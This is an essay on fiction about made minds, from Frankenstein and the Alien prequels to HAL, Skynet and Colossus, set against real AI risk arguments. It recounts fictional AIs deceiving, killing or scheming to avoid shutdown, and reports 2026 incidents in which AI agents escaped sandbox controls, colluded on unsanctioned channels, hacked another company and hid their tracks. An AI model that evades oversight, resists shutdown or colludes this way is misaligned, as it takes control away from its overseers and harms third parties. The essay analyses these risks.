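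Monica, whose son lies in a coma-like sleep, permanently activates David's love for her. Her son recovers and comes home, and after several accidents her husband wants to return David to the factory, which would destroy him. She leaves him in a forest instead. He spends the rest of the film looking for the Blue Fairy from *Pinocchio*, who he thinks can make him a real boy, so that Monica will love him. Two thousand years later, humans have died out without any robot uprising, and the surviving machines give David one day with a copy of Monica. David never seeks revenge on her, though she abandoned him much as Victor abandoned his creature.

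### The Engineers, Weyland and David

Scott told Physics Today that he returned to direct in the *Alien* series after more than thirty years because nobody had asked who made the alien creature, or why. In his two prequels, a species called the Engineers makes humans, the industrialist Peter Weyland makes David, and David breeds the creature. Most of the main characters are looking for a maker, running from one or trying to become one.

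*Prometheus* opens with a pale giant, one of the Engineers, who drinks a dark liquid beside a waterfall and falls apart, and his DNA starts new life in the water. McWilliam, in *Beyond the Mountains of Madness*, takes this as a sign that the Engineers will destroy themselves for a greater cause. Thousands of years later, the archaeologists Elizabeth Shaw and Charlie Holloway find the same star map in the art of several ancient cultures. They believe it is an invitation, and Weyland pays for the voyage. On a distant moon they find dead Engineers and a cargo of black liquid that breeds monsters. The Engineers had meant to take the cargo to Earth.

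The characters in *Prometheus* never learn why the Engineers want to destroy humanity. Shaw wants to know what humans did to deserve it, and David tells her only that to create, one must sometimes destroy first. Scott said in an interview reported by AvPGalaxy (2017) that the Engineers came back from time to time, saw humans killing the planet and one another "like a bunch of children", and decided to wipe the planet clean. On this account, the Engineers judge their creation by its conduct after doing little to raise it.

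Weyland is old and near death, and he has hidden on board because he wants the Engineers to extend his life. He calls David the closest thing to a son he will ever have, although his daughter, Meredith Vickers, is on the same ship. Pekşen sees David as the embodiment of Weyland's wishes, since David doesn't age and need not die. Weyland also tells the crew in a recorded speech that David has no soul, while David has to stand and listen.

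Holloway, who came to ask his makers a question, starts drinking when he finds them dead. He has needled David throughout the voyage for not being real. When David asks why Holloway thinks people made him, Holloway answers, "Because we could," in the version Pekşen quotes. David asks whether Holloway can imagine how disappointing it would be to hear that from his own creator.

In *Prometheus*, Holloway thinks that why the Engineers made humans is the most important question anyone could ask, but when David asks why humans made him, Holloway treats it as small talk and answers "because we could". He doesn't notice that he has either insulted David or lost any ground for complaint if the Engineers give him the same answer. Gizmodo's *One theory that finally explains what's going on* suggests that he could also have said "to serve us". That would have been closer to the truth about David, but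 no more comforting. Scientific American's *The Life Engineers* traces the question back to Shelley's abandoned creature.

David then asks how far Holloway would go to get his answers. Holloway says he would do anything, and David slips a drop of the black liquid into his drink. Den of Geek's *Prometheus: Is David the Franchise’s Hidden Protagonist?* describes this exchange as consent only in David's mind. Holloway infects Shaw before falling fatally ill, and she has to have a growing monster cut out of her.

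Den of Geek reads *Prometheus* as a black comedy in which a badly treated servant takes revenge on his masters. Pekşen instead sees David as an obedient son who harms other people while doing research for his father. David's poisoning of Holloway fits Pekşen's reading better, because it comes after Weyland secretly tells him to try harder. But nobody in the film tells David to choose Holloway, the crew member who has insulted him most. Weyland's order and David's grudge both gave him a reason to do it, so the poisoning doesn't show which mattered more.

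David expects to be free once Weyland is no longer around to program him, and he tells Shaw that everyone wants their parents dead. Weyland has David wake the last living Engineer and ask for more life. The Engineer tears off David's head and kills Weyland. "There is nothing," Weyland says as he dies, and David's severed head replies, "I know." Weyland's own maker, rather than the android he created, punishes him for his pride.

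### Walter, the less human model

*Alien: Covenant* opens on the day David first wakes, years before the main story. Weyland shows him a room full of masterpieces, including a copy of Michelangelo's *David*, from which the android takes his name. In the dialogue quoted in Film Colossus' *Literary analysis of Alien*, Weyland says that all this art means nothing beside the question of where people come from. "You seek your creator. I am looking at mine," David answers. He adds that he will serve Weyland, but that Weyland will die and he will not, and Weyland then tells him to bring the tea.

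Stefan Bolea (2018) argues in *Philosophy Now* that people obey gods partly because they fear death and hope for a reward. He traces David's defiance to the absence of these motives, since David has nothing to fear and can expect to outlast anyone who might reward him. Michael Fassbender, who plays David, told Den of Geek that the character had looked up to his maker, Weyland, until he saw Weyland's failings and mortality.

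Between the films, Shaw repairs David and they travel to a world of the Engineers. David releases the black liquid over a crowded city, killing everyone there. Scott told AvPGalaxy that David "has no respect for Engineers and no respect for human beings". When colonists from the ship *Covenant* land ten years later, David calls humans "a dying species, grasping for resurrection" (quoted in Screen Anarchy's *Destroy All Monsters*, 2017) and says he won't let them start again. His contempt has understandable causes, but he never explains why mortal or careless makers deserve extermination, and most of the Engineers he killed had never met him.

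The *Covenant* has its own android, Walter, a later model with the same face as David. David teaches him to play the flute and says it must be frustrating not to be allowed to create even a simple tune. Walter explains that David's model "disturbed people" because it was too human and thought for itself, so the company built its successors with fewer complications. David says this made them "more like machines," and Walter says he supposes so.

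Walter says the company changed its design because customers felt uneasy. He doesn't mention harm, and the company could hardly have known what happened to the crew of the *Prometheus*. It removed whatever made people uncomfortable, including the ability to compose, and the new model seems to be obedient as well. Walter loses a hand protecting Daniels, one of the crew. David says this must be love, and Walter calls it duty. The redesign appears to work, since Walter never harms anyone in his care. Fassbender describes him as a straightforward, logical synthetic who serves the ship, whereas David's human qualities have grown through ten years without maintenance.

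The redesign leaves David unchanged, however. Walter soon notices that something is wrong with him, because David quotes "Ozymandias," by Mary Shelley's husband Percy, and credits it to Byron. "When a note is off, it eventually destroys the whole symphony," Walter tells him. He refuses to join David, and they fight. David survives and returns to the ship, where Daniels mistakes him for Walter, the more reliable model, because the two look alike. She discovers who he is only as he seals her in her sleeping capsule, with 2,000 colonists asleep around her.

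David spends his years alone trying to be an artist. He admires Wagner and Michelangelo, but he produces a parasite. Film Colossus reads this as bitter irony about a being who wants to create and can only destroy. The Escapist traces David's anger to his inability to reproduce, literally or otherwise, and compares his ruined fortress to the world of Frankenstein. He has repeated his makers' faults, since he cut up Shaw's body for materials and breeds his creatures because he can. The creatures demand nothing of him, and he treats them more gently than Weyland treated him.

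Den of Geek's *Ridley Scott’s Third Alien Prequel Will Focus On David* reports that in 2026 Scott still hoped to make a third prequel, focused on David. He linked the character to present-day worries about AI: "AIs can go off. And if they do, it's like a bomb."

### Is the making of a mind the offence?

People often draw the same moral from all of these stories. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. The power to make a thinking being belongs to God or to nature, and people have no right to it.
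2. Anyone who makes one anyway acts from hubris, the kind of pride that ignores human limits.
3. Hubris brings punishment, and the being itself delivers it.

So whoever makes a mind should expect it to destroy him.

Shelley gave the religious claim some support in a remark, quoted in the Aberystwyth essay, that any human attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world" would have frightful effects. But Hunt warns against reading the novel as a tale against science, since Shelley read widely in the subject and went to see scientists' demonstrations. The claim also has a secular version, that nobody understands minds well enough to make one responsibly. Victor certainly doesn't, as he has spent months on the creature's body and has no plan for when it wakes.

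Pride explains Weyland and Nathan much better than it explains the other makers. Hobby is mourning his son, Victor is mourning his mother, Rotwang wants back a woman who left him, and Tyrell runs a business. If "pride" is stretched to cover all of them, it means little more than "wanted to make a mind", and the second step of the plot then only repeats that they made one.

The idea of punishment fits the plots worst of all. In the novel, an innocent servant, Justine, hangs for the murder of Victor's brother. Caleb suffers for Nathan's conduct, and Shaw for Weyland's. Hobby's creation doesn't punish him and only wants its mother. When a creature does attack its maker, the maker has usually mistreated it as well as made it. Victor abandons his creature and breaks his promise, Tyrell sells people with four years to live, and Nathan locks up a mind he intends to erase. Hunt therefore reads *Frankenstein*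 as a study of child abuse. She thinks people would owe any minds they make the kind of upbringing they owe their children, and she finds a hint of this in computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1948 proposal to train machines as one teaches a child.

Someone who favours the older moral can answer that neglect and pride have the same source. A man who works alone and in secret, for his own glory, is unlikely to look after what he makes well. Pekşen's reading partly supports this, because she thinks hubris leads Victor and Weyland to deny their responsibility to others. But this is an argument for better makers, and it leaves open whether a humble and attentive one would do any harm.

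Victor's fear about the female creature is a more serious problem for the view that neglect is to blame. Hunt compares it to the thought experiments of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about machines more intelligent than people. Even a pair of happy, well-treated creatures might have descendants whose interests clash with those of humans. Readers never find out whether this would happen, because Victor destroys the female creature before she wakes.

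David is also a hard case, because Weyland doesn't abandon him. Weyland keeps him close, educates him and calls him son, but David still comes to look down on him, partly because Weyland will die, which kindness could not have changed. Pekşen holds makers and creatures equally responsible for the chaos. This suits David better than Hunt's reading would, because David knows what it is like to have a careless maker and becomes a much worse one. Still, Weyland built him as a servant and ended their first conversation by sending him for tea, so the films don't show how David would have treated a kinder maker.

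### Del Toro's cruel father

Guillermo del Toro's *Frankenstein* (2025) puts more of the blame on the maker than Shelley's novel does. According to Netflix Tudum's *'Frankenstein' Ending Explained* (2025), Victor's father, a great surgeon, drills him in anatomy and strikes him across the face for wrong answers. Victor grows up to treat the Creature in much the same way. He chains it in a cellar, loses patience because the only word it can say is "Victor", and sets fire to the tower with the Creature inside.

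Del Toro also adds a backer, Heinrich Harlander, an arms dealer who pays for the experiment because he is dying of syphilis and wants Victor to put his brain into the new body. Like Weyland, he wants to prolong his life, but he dies without getting the new body. Scott Collura, a film writer who appeared on the WBUR programme, called him essentially a venture capitalist.

The film's most important changes to the novel are to the deaths. In the novel, the creature kills Victor's bride, Elizabeth. In the film, she is engaged to Victor's brother William, and she dies when Victor shoots at the Creature and hits her. The dying William tells Victor, "You are the monster." At the end, Victor admits his faults and the Creature forgives him. BFI's *Frankenstein* (2025) calls the story a cautionary tale about awful parenting.

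SlashFilm's *Guillermo Del Toro's Frankenstein Doubles Down On The Most Important Part* contrasts del Toro's Creature with Shelley's, who murders a child and frames an innocent woman. Defector's *Guillermo del Toro’s Frankenstein Is Flawed Because His Creature Is Not* (2025) considers the difference a weakness. The objection is good, even though del Toro's Creature kills sailors and fatally injures William. Shelley asks readers to pity someone who has strangled a small boy and to decide how much his misery excuses, while del Toro makes the Creature much easier to pity.

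Guillermo del Toro's comments on AI and his *Frankenstein* seem to conflict. In an interview published by KPBS (2025), he said he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of "the tech bros", who create things without considering the consequences. But Eastern Mirror quotes him as saying that the film is "not intended as a metaphor" for the dangers of AI, and that he fears natural stupidity more than artificial intelligence. The two remarks are compatible if he is criticizing the people who build AI rather than the technology.

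### Asimov's complaint and his unreliable rules

As a teenager in the 1930s, Isaac Asimov was bored by stories in which robots destroy their creators, according to Encyclopedia.com's article on *I, Robot*. He later called the attitude behind them the "Frankenstein complex" and defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". In a passage quoted by Aberystwyth University, he described Čapek's *R.U.R.* as the Frankenstein story again, on a planetary scale.

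Isaac Asimov wasn't the only writer to object to the plot in which a created being turns on its maker. In 1939 Eando Binder published a story called "I, Robot", in which people hunt a gentle robot, Adam Link, for the accidental death of his maker. Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) notes that Asimov's publisher later used the title for a collection of Asimov's stories, against his wishes.

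Asimov argued that a robot is an artifact like any other, and no more sacrilegious. People put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers, so he thought designers should build safety into robots too. His Three Laws of Robotics were meant to provide that safety. The First Law is essentially Bishop's promise to Ripley not to harm people or let them come to harm. The Second requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

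Asimov's critics often reply that most of his robot stories are about his laws of robotics going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order is weak because they gave it without urgency, and the robot's instinct for self-preservation is strong because its makers strengthened it to protect their investment. At a certain distance from the pool the two balance, and the robot circles there indefinitely. To free it, one engineer has to walk out into the lethal heat, because the rule against letting humans come to harm overrides both the order and the instinct.

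In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the owners are at fault. Robots at a research station keep dragging scientists out of mild radiation, so the managers order some without the clause that forbids letting humans come to harm through inaction. When an angry researcher tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among dozens of identical ones. It later comes close to attacking the psychologist who exposes it. The managers changed a rule that got in their way, rather as the Company cancels Ash's other priorities.

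These stories damage Asimov's case less than the critics suggest, because his engineers find the fault and usually correct it, as he thought happens with any artifact. But a robot, unlike a hilt, has to decide what counts as harm. Chris Stokes, a philosopher quoted by Mind Matters (2019), argues that the First Law fails because its language is ambiguous and many ethical problems have no simple yes-or-no answer.

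Stokes also objects that the Second Law would keep sentient beings as slaves. The laws impose no duties on a robot's makers in return for its obedience, so Batty would have had the same complaint under Asimov's rules, but no means to act on it. Machines that obey the rules can still act against people. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that run the world's economy conclude that humanity will come to harm without them, so they quietly ruin the careers of people who want to switch them off.

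## Machines that surpass or replace people, compared with real AI

A takeover plot is a story in which machines gain control over people or destroy them. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", computers take control without killing anyone, and most people never notice. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer network Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. People describe both as machines "taking over", but they also use the phrase for less violent outcomes, in which machines outperform people, take their work, or leave them behind or unable to manage alone.

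### What "taking over" can mean

HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, outperforms people from the start. He runs the spacecraft, beats the astronaut Frank Poole at chess and reads the crew's lips when they shut themselves in a pod to talk in private. Until something goes wrong, his ability benefits the crew, who have little to do but eat, exercise and give a television interview.

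In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers take people's work. Ten years after Helena's visit to the factory, robots are cheap and do jobs all over the world, and people are having fewer and fewer children. People do this to each other by making, selling and buying robots, before the robots revolt. The robots then besiege the factory and kill everyone in it except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Years later they can find no other living human, and they can't make more robots because Helena has burned the formula. But two of the robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek thought this a hopeful ending and was disappointed when critics called the play pessimistic.

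In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer takes control of humanity. The United States gives the computer, Colossus, command of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments restore it too late to save a Siberian town. The computers merge and offer humanity peace and plenty under their rule. Colossus kills thousands of people to discourage interference, but it does not want to exterminate humanity. It tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that people will love it in time.

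The people in *The Matrix* (1999) don't know that they have lost control. Machines keep them asleep in pods, draw power from their bodies and feed them a simulation of life in the late twentieth century. In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, Scalzi compares these machines to vampires, which need their hosts alive.

In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains that Skynet wants people dead because it saw all humans as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". According to *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet became self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and its frightened operators tried to shut it down. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

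People can also become dependent on machines without a war. In *WALL-E* (2008), the passengers of the starliner *Axiom* have spent centuries in hovering chairs while robots do everything, and they have grown so fat and weak that they can barely stand. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) uses a scheme that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew from 300 works, in which each hope about AI has a parallel fear. The *Axiom* fits this scheme well, since its passengers have the life of ease that people hope robots will provide, and it has made them dependent.

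In *Her*, Theodore Twombly falls in love with Samantha, an operating system who begins by sorting out his inbox. She soon learns and thinks much faster than he can, and finally leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere he can't follow. Bleasdale, in *Will HAL Kill Hollywood*, describes this as running off to join a commune, since one of Samantha's new friends is an AI based on the writings of Alan Watts, who popularized Buddhism.

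Machines can surpass people, replace them or conquer them, and one often happens without the others. In *Her*, Samantha surpasses Theodore without trying to control him. The *Axiom*'s passengers in *WALL-E* lose their work and their strength without being conquered. The resistance fighters in *The Terminator* have lost almost everything except their independence. A clerk who expects software to take her job and a scientist who expects extinction may both say they fear machines taking over, but they would want different laws.

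### The argument for catastrophic risk

The main argument for catastrophic risk from AI involves no robot army. In plain terms it runs like this:

1. People will build AI systems that can plan and act more effectively than they can in most fields.
2. Such a system will pursue a goal that differs somewhat from what its makers wanted, because nobody can spell out everything that people care about, or reliably train it into a machine.
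3. Whatever the goal is, a shutdown or a correction would probably keep the system from reaching it.
4. A system that understands this has a reason to avoid being stopped, and to hide what it is doing.
5. If the system is capable enough, people may fail to stop it.

In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) uses a request to get to the airport as quickly as possible to illustrate the gap between what people ask for and what they intend, which researchers call misalignment. A human driver knows without being told not to run anyone over, steal a car or cut through a playground. A machine may not, and listing every unacceptable shortcut could be impossible. Rojas quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees the danger in combining a very capable machine with people who have "an imperfect ability to specify human preferences".

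The airport example also shows why a machine without any survival instinct might resist its owner. If the passenger changes his mind and reaches for the brake, a car that follows only his original instruction would treat him as an obstacle because he is slowing it down.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, once compared worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars" (quoted in Baker). He thought such systems were too far off to matter, a view that is much less convincing now that AI systems prove famous theorems.

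A better objection is that the argument describes a system that pursues its goal almost regardless of the consequences, while a system can also give up or ask for help. If training made it accept correction, it would have much less reason to resist. Developers try to train systems this way, so much of the dispute is about whether the training will keep working as systems become more capable, and whether anyone would notice in time if it didn't. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told National Geographic that experts are still debating whether chatbots are a step towards machines like those in films.

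Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who will use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". He was responding to warnings from inside the industry, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Ash in *Alien* illustrates Franzen's worry, because he is a machine that does what his owner wants. This worry doesn't refute the argument about misalignment, because a machine could be dangerous whether or not it does what its owner wants.

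### How well the film machines fit

The machine in this argument has something in common with HAL, Skynet, Colossus and AUTO, the autopilot of the *Axiom* in *WALL-E*.

| Machine | What its makers wanted | What it does instead | Why it resists being stopped | What the film adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Accurate reports, and secrecy about the mission | Kills the people he has to deceive | He thinks the mission needs him | Pride and fear |
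| Skynet | National defence | Attacks everyone | Shutdown would destroy it | A sudden awakening, and one enemy for all humanity |
| Colossus | Peace through deterrence | Rules the world to prevent war | Without its missiles it couldn't keep the peace | A wish for respect and love |
| AUTO | Safety for the passengers | Keeps them in space when Earth has begun to recover | The captain's override would break its order | A switch within reach |

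*2001* leaves HAL's motives unclear, but an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke explains them. In a passage that Rojas quotes, Mission Control finds a conflict between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". HAL has boasted to a television interviewer that "no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023), but his superiors have ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake.

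HAL then reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, and they agree to disconnect him if he is wrong. He lip-reads their conversation and kills Poole and the three sleeping crew members. When he refuses to let Dave Bowman back on board, he says that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". His reasoning is very close to that in the risk argument. His conflicting orders are less typical of that argument, which requires only a single instruction that leaves something out.

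Like HAL, Skynet attacks in *Terminator 2* because people are trying to switch it off, or "pull the plug", as ABC News' *AI might be watching you* puts it. The film adds a moment of awakening, at 2.14 a.m., when Skynet changes from a tool into an enemy. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* identifies the assumption that AI will become self-aware and "decide to hoard the Earth for itself". The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on either, because a system could have the wrong goal from the day its makers switch it on and never be conscious.

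Skynet's decision to exterminate humanity looks like pure malice, since killing a few operators would have prevented the shutdown. But if other people would have tried again, a machine determined to survive would have reason to treat everyone as a threat, and extermination would follow from that goal. Reese's account of a decision that took a microsecond is too short to settle the matter.

AUTO, the autopilot of the starship *Axiom* in the family film *WALL-E*, is the best match of the four. The head of the corporation that built the ship came to believe that Earth was past saving, so he secretly ordered the autopilots never to return. The order was reasonable in 2110. By 2805 a plant is growing on Earth and the captain wants to go home, but AUTO has the plant thrown out and locks him in his quarters when he tries to override the order. AUTO does this because it is still following an instruction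 whose author did not foresee that Earth might recover, not because it is angry or has become conscious.

### Skynet Day

*The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (Greenbaum, 2026), published on 5 July 2026, compared HAL with current technology. Its summary included the claim that "nothing of the sort can happen yet". A little over two weeks later, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. According to OpenAI's account, which Rojas summarizes, its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into other organizations' systems.

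In August 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluators were scoring them. In *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, Wright (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel concluded that agents with a seemingly harmless task had set themselves dangerous sub-goals, organized into hierarchies and tried to hide what they had done.

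Some people began calling 22 July "Skynet Day". Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, list other scenes that came to mind: HAL reading lips, the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use an elevator, and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door. In each scene, a machine or creature that people thought they had under control turns out to be cleverer than they knew, which fits the break-in much better than Skynet's nuclear war does.

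Rojas, writing in October, argues that HAL is a more useful warning than Skynet. The astronauts become obstacles to HAL's goal, but he doesn't hate them. The agents had no apparent grudge against Hugging Face either. Rojas points to OpenAI's finding that some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others put more effort into reasoning and tried riskier and riskier methods.

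HAL is the better comparison on motive, but he differs from the agents in two ways. He couldn't obey both of his orders, whereas the agents could have followed the rules and failed the test, as some of them did. He also killed to avoid disconnection, while the agents seem to have wanted a better score. The break-in is therefore good evidence that capable systems will pursue a goal in ways their makers never intended. It is weaker evidence that such systems will fight to stay switched on, though the agents' attempts to cover their tracks give that idea some support.

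### Five film assumptions in December 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need bodies, because they could use stolen credentials and software flaws. *Colossus* anticipated this better than most films with androids. Its computer can't act physically, so it kills Guardian's designer by ordering Soviet agents to shoot him and threatening Moscow if they refuse.

HAL is a single, lasting individual. He has a name, a date on which he became operational, one set of memories and something like a death, when Bowman pulls out his modules and HAL sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly. A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers, and a company can run many copies of it at once, each with its own conversation or task. The copies may share no memories, and the company may replace them all with a new model within months. It is harder to say whether an AI meant to do something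 when hundreds of agents took part and others gave up. *Her* comes closest to showing this kind of AI. Samantha tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 other people while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 of them.

**Feelings.** Scalzi thinks film AIs act human because they descend from the monsters of legend and literature, which were once human. Whether real AI systems feel anything is disputed. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* reported that Anthropic had banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models and that the company is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

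Suleyman has also called work on protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", according to a TechSpot article of December 2026, because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. His concern is a reason for developers to be careful about what they teach a model, whether or not it can suffer. A model's own statements don't settle whether it can suffer, since it learned to write about feelings from people who have them. *2001* handles this question more carefully than most films. When the interviewer asks whether HAL has genuine emotions, Bowman says HAL acts as though he does, but doubts that anyone can truthfully answer.

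**Hostility.** Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wished anybody harm, but they can still harm the owner of a server they hack, and the hostile humans Franzen describes can use AI to do harm deliberately. The films are misleading if viewers conclude from them that a machine must hate people to endanger them. AUTO and HAL both seem to endanger people without hating them.

**Skill at logic but not art.** Screen robots of the 1960s said "does not compute" when they met an emotion or a paradox. In *I, Robot* (2004), a detective asks a robot whether it can write a symphony or paint a masterpiece, confident that it can't. Real AI became known for fluent writing and pictures while it still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic, so if anything the films had the order backwards.

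Theatre-makers in the Czech Republic marked the centenary of *R.U.R.* with *AI: When a Robot Writes a Play* (2021). GPT-2, an early language model, generated 90 per cent of the script, while a dramaturge set up the scenes and chose among its suggestions. AI-generated work has since become commonplace. Image generators produced the collage that accompanies Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) and the picture of a robot staring at knives above Franzen's article. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, campaigns and their supporters had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections. These examples show that people will use and pay for work made by machines, though they don't prove that machines make great art.

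Real AI systems have caught up in logic as well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. But real AI still makes mistakes, which HAL boasted of never doing. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrawn three of them a day later because of a sign error.

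### Too much alarm and too little

The films were most alarmist about motive and timing. No AI has declared war on humanity. In the films, HAL becomes operational in 1992 and Skynet in 1997, decades before real systems could do comparable work. Some experts also expected such machines too early. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised on the set of *2001*, and in 1965 his fellow pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

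Films also tend to leave out the benefits of AI, because a computer that reliably helps people creates little drama. HAL is helpful for a while, but the audience is waiting for him to go wrong. Even the play *R.U.R.*, which deals at length with cheap goods and the end of drudgery, has its robots kill almost everyone.

The films can also encourage complacency, which is easier to miss because they look so frightening. Bowman can disable HAL by crawling into one room and removing modules by hand, and the *Axiom*'s captain can turn off the ship's autopilot with a switch. *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) is more pessimistic. Its heroes look for Skynet's central core and learn that there isn't one, because the program has spread through computers all over the world. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could potentially take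 over the entire internet in six to twelve months. *Terminator 3* is closer to that warning than the two better Terminator films before it.

Governments choose to give Colossus and Skynet control of their missiles, so a viewer might conclude that people will be safe if they never give a machine that power. But OpenAI's agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. *2001* is also optimistic about using one machine to check another. An identical 9000 computer on Earth reveals that HAL has made an error. In July 2026, however, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another pooled what they knew and kept going.

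AI has also become more ordinary than films suggested. On screen it usually belongs to an army, a corporation or a spaceship's crew, and few people meet it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. *WALL-E* and *Her* are better guides to such widespread use than *The Terminator*, because both are about people who rely on a pleasant machine. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media covered in November 2026, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though this may be because lonely people are more likely to look for a friend in AI, as Theodore does in *Her*.

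## The argument that films mislead the public, step by step

A film can be wrong about AI without misleading anybody, if its viewers forget it or never took it as information. People who complain about *The Terminator* tend to go straight from the film's mistakes to the public's, but several separate claims lie in between. Set out one at a time, their argument runs like this:

1. Films portray AI in a skewed way.
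2. The public meets these portrayals.
3. Meeting them changes what people believe about AI.
4. The changed beliefs are less accurate than the ones they replaced.
5. Those beliefs alter what people trust, use or want the law to do.

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be about 33 per cent sure of all five together (0.8 to the fifth power).

The claims need different kinds of evidence. To show that films are skewed, researchers have to count portrayals in a sample that others could reproduce, and compare them with a benchmark such as real systems. Box-office figures help show that the public sees the portrayals, but people also encounter the Terminator in headlines and jokes without seeing the film. It is harder to show that this exposure changes beliefs. Science-fiction fans may think differently about AI because of what they watch, or they may watch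 it because they already thought that way, so researchers need to run experiments or follow the same people for years.

Testing the accuracy of a viewer's beliefs requires questions with known answers. A viewer who leaves the cinema more frightened of AI has changed her attitude, meaning how far she favours or opposes the technology. Unlike an expectation about the future, an attitude can't be true or false. The right answers also change. In 2018 the Royal Society's report put humanlike AI decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Anyone who expected it sooner because of a film would have looked misled then, but looks much less so after the progress of 2026.

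The last claim needs evidence of what people did, such as patients refusing a useful diagnostic program or legislators passing a bad law, and some reason to think the belief caused it.

### How a story might change a belief

Researchers usually appeal to one of three mechanisms. One is cultivation, the theory that long exposure to recurring portrayals makes viewers see the world as more like those portrayals. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s for American television, where violent crime is far more common than in life. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to overestimate the danger they faced. The theory depends on repetition, and few people watch AI films for hours every day. Later researchers have applied it to single genres, including science fiction, but it predicts a shift in one direction only if the films in a genre mostly agree.

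Transportation, or absorption in a story, may lower resistance to what the story implies. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on it in 2000. One of their texts was a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and found fewer false notes in it. A single good film could influence viewers in the same way. A viewer hoping Ava will escape from Nathan's house in *Ex Machina* is unlikely to ask why a machine would want to leave.

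The third mechanism is that vivid examples come to mind easily. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A metal skeleton with red eyes is easier to recall than a credit-scoring program that treats some applicants unfairly. This could affect even people who don't believe the film or have never seen it. Priming means bringing something to mind shortly before a question so that it may influence the answer, and its effect may fade quickly.

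These mechanisms predict different things. If cultivation is the cause, people who have watched a lot of science fiction for years should differ from those who haven't. If transportation is the cause, absorbed viewers should differ from bored ones after a single film. Vivid examples should sway anyone who has just been reminded of them, regardless of their viewing habits.

### Javorsky and Hermann on distortion

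Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI and other technologies. She says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a ...". She thinks that people asked to imagine a powerful AI picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems are not malevolent.

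According to the Royal Society's report, news organizations short of time and advertising income choose images that are both familiar and sensational, and in Britain they usually illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator. This is good evidence that the public encounters these portrayals, because the news shows the film's robot even to people who would never go to see the film.

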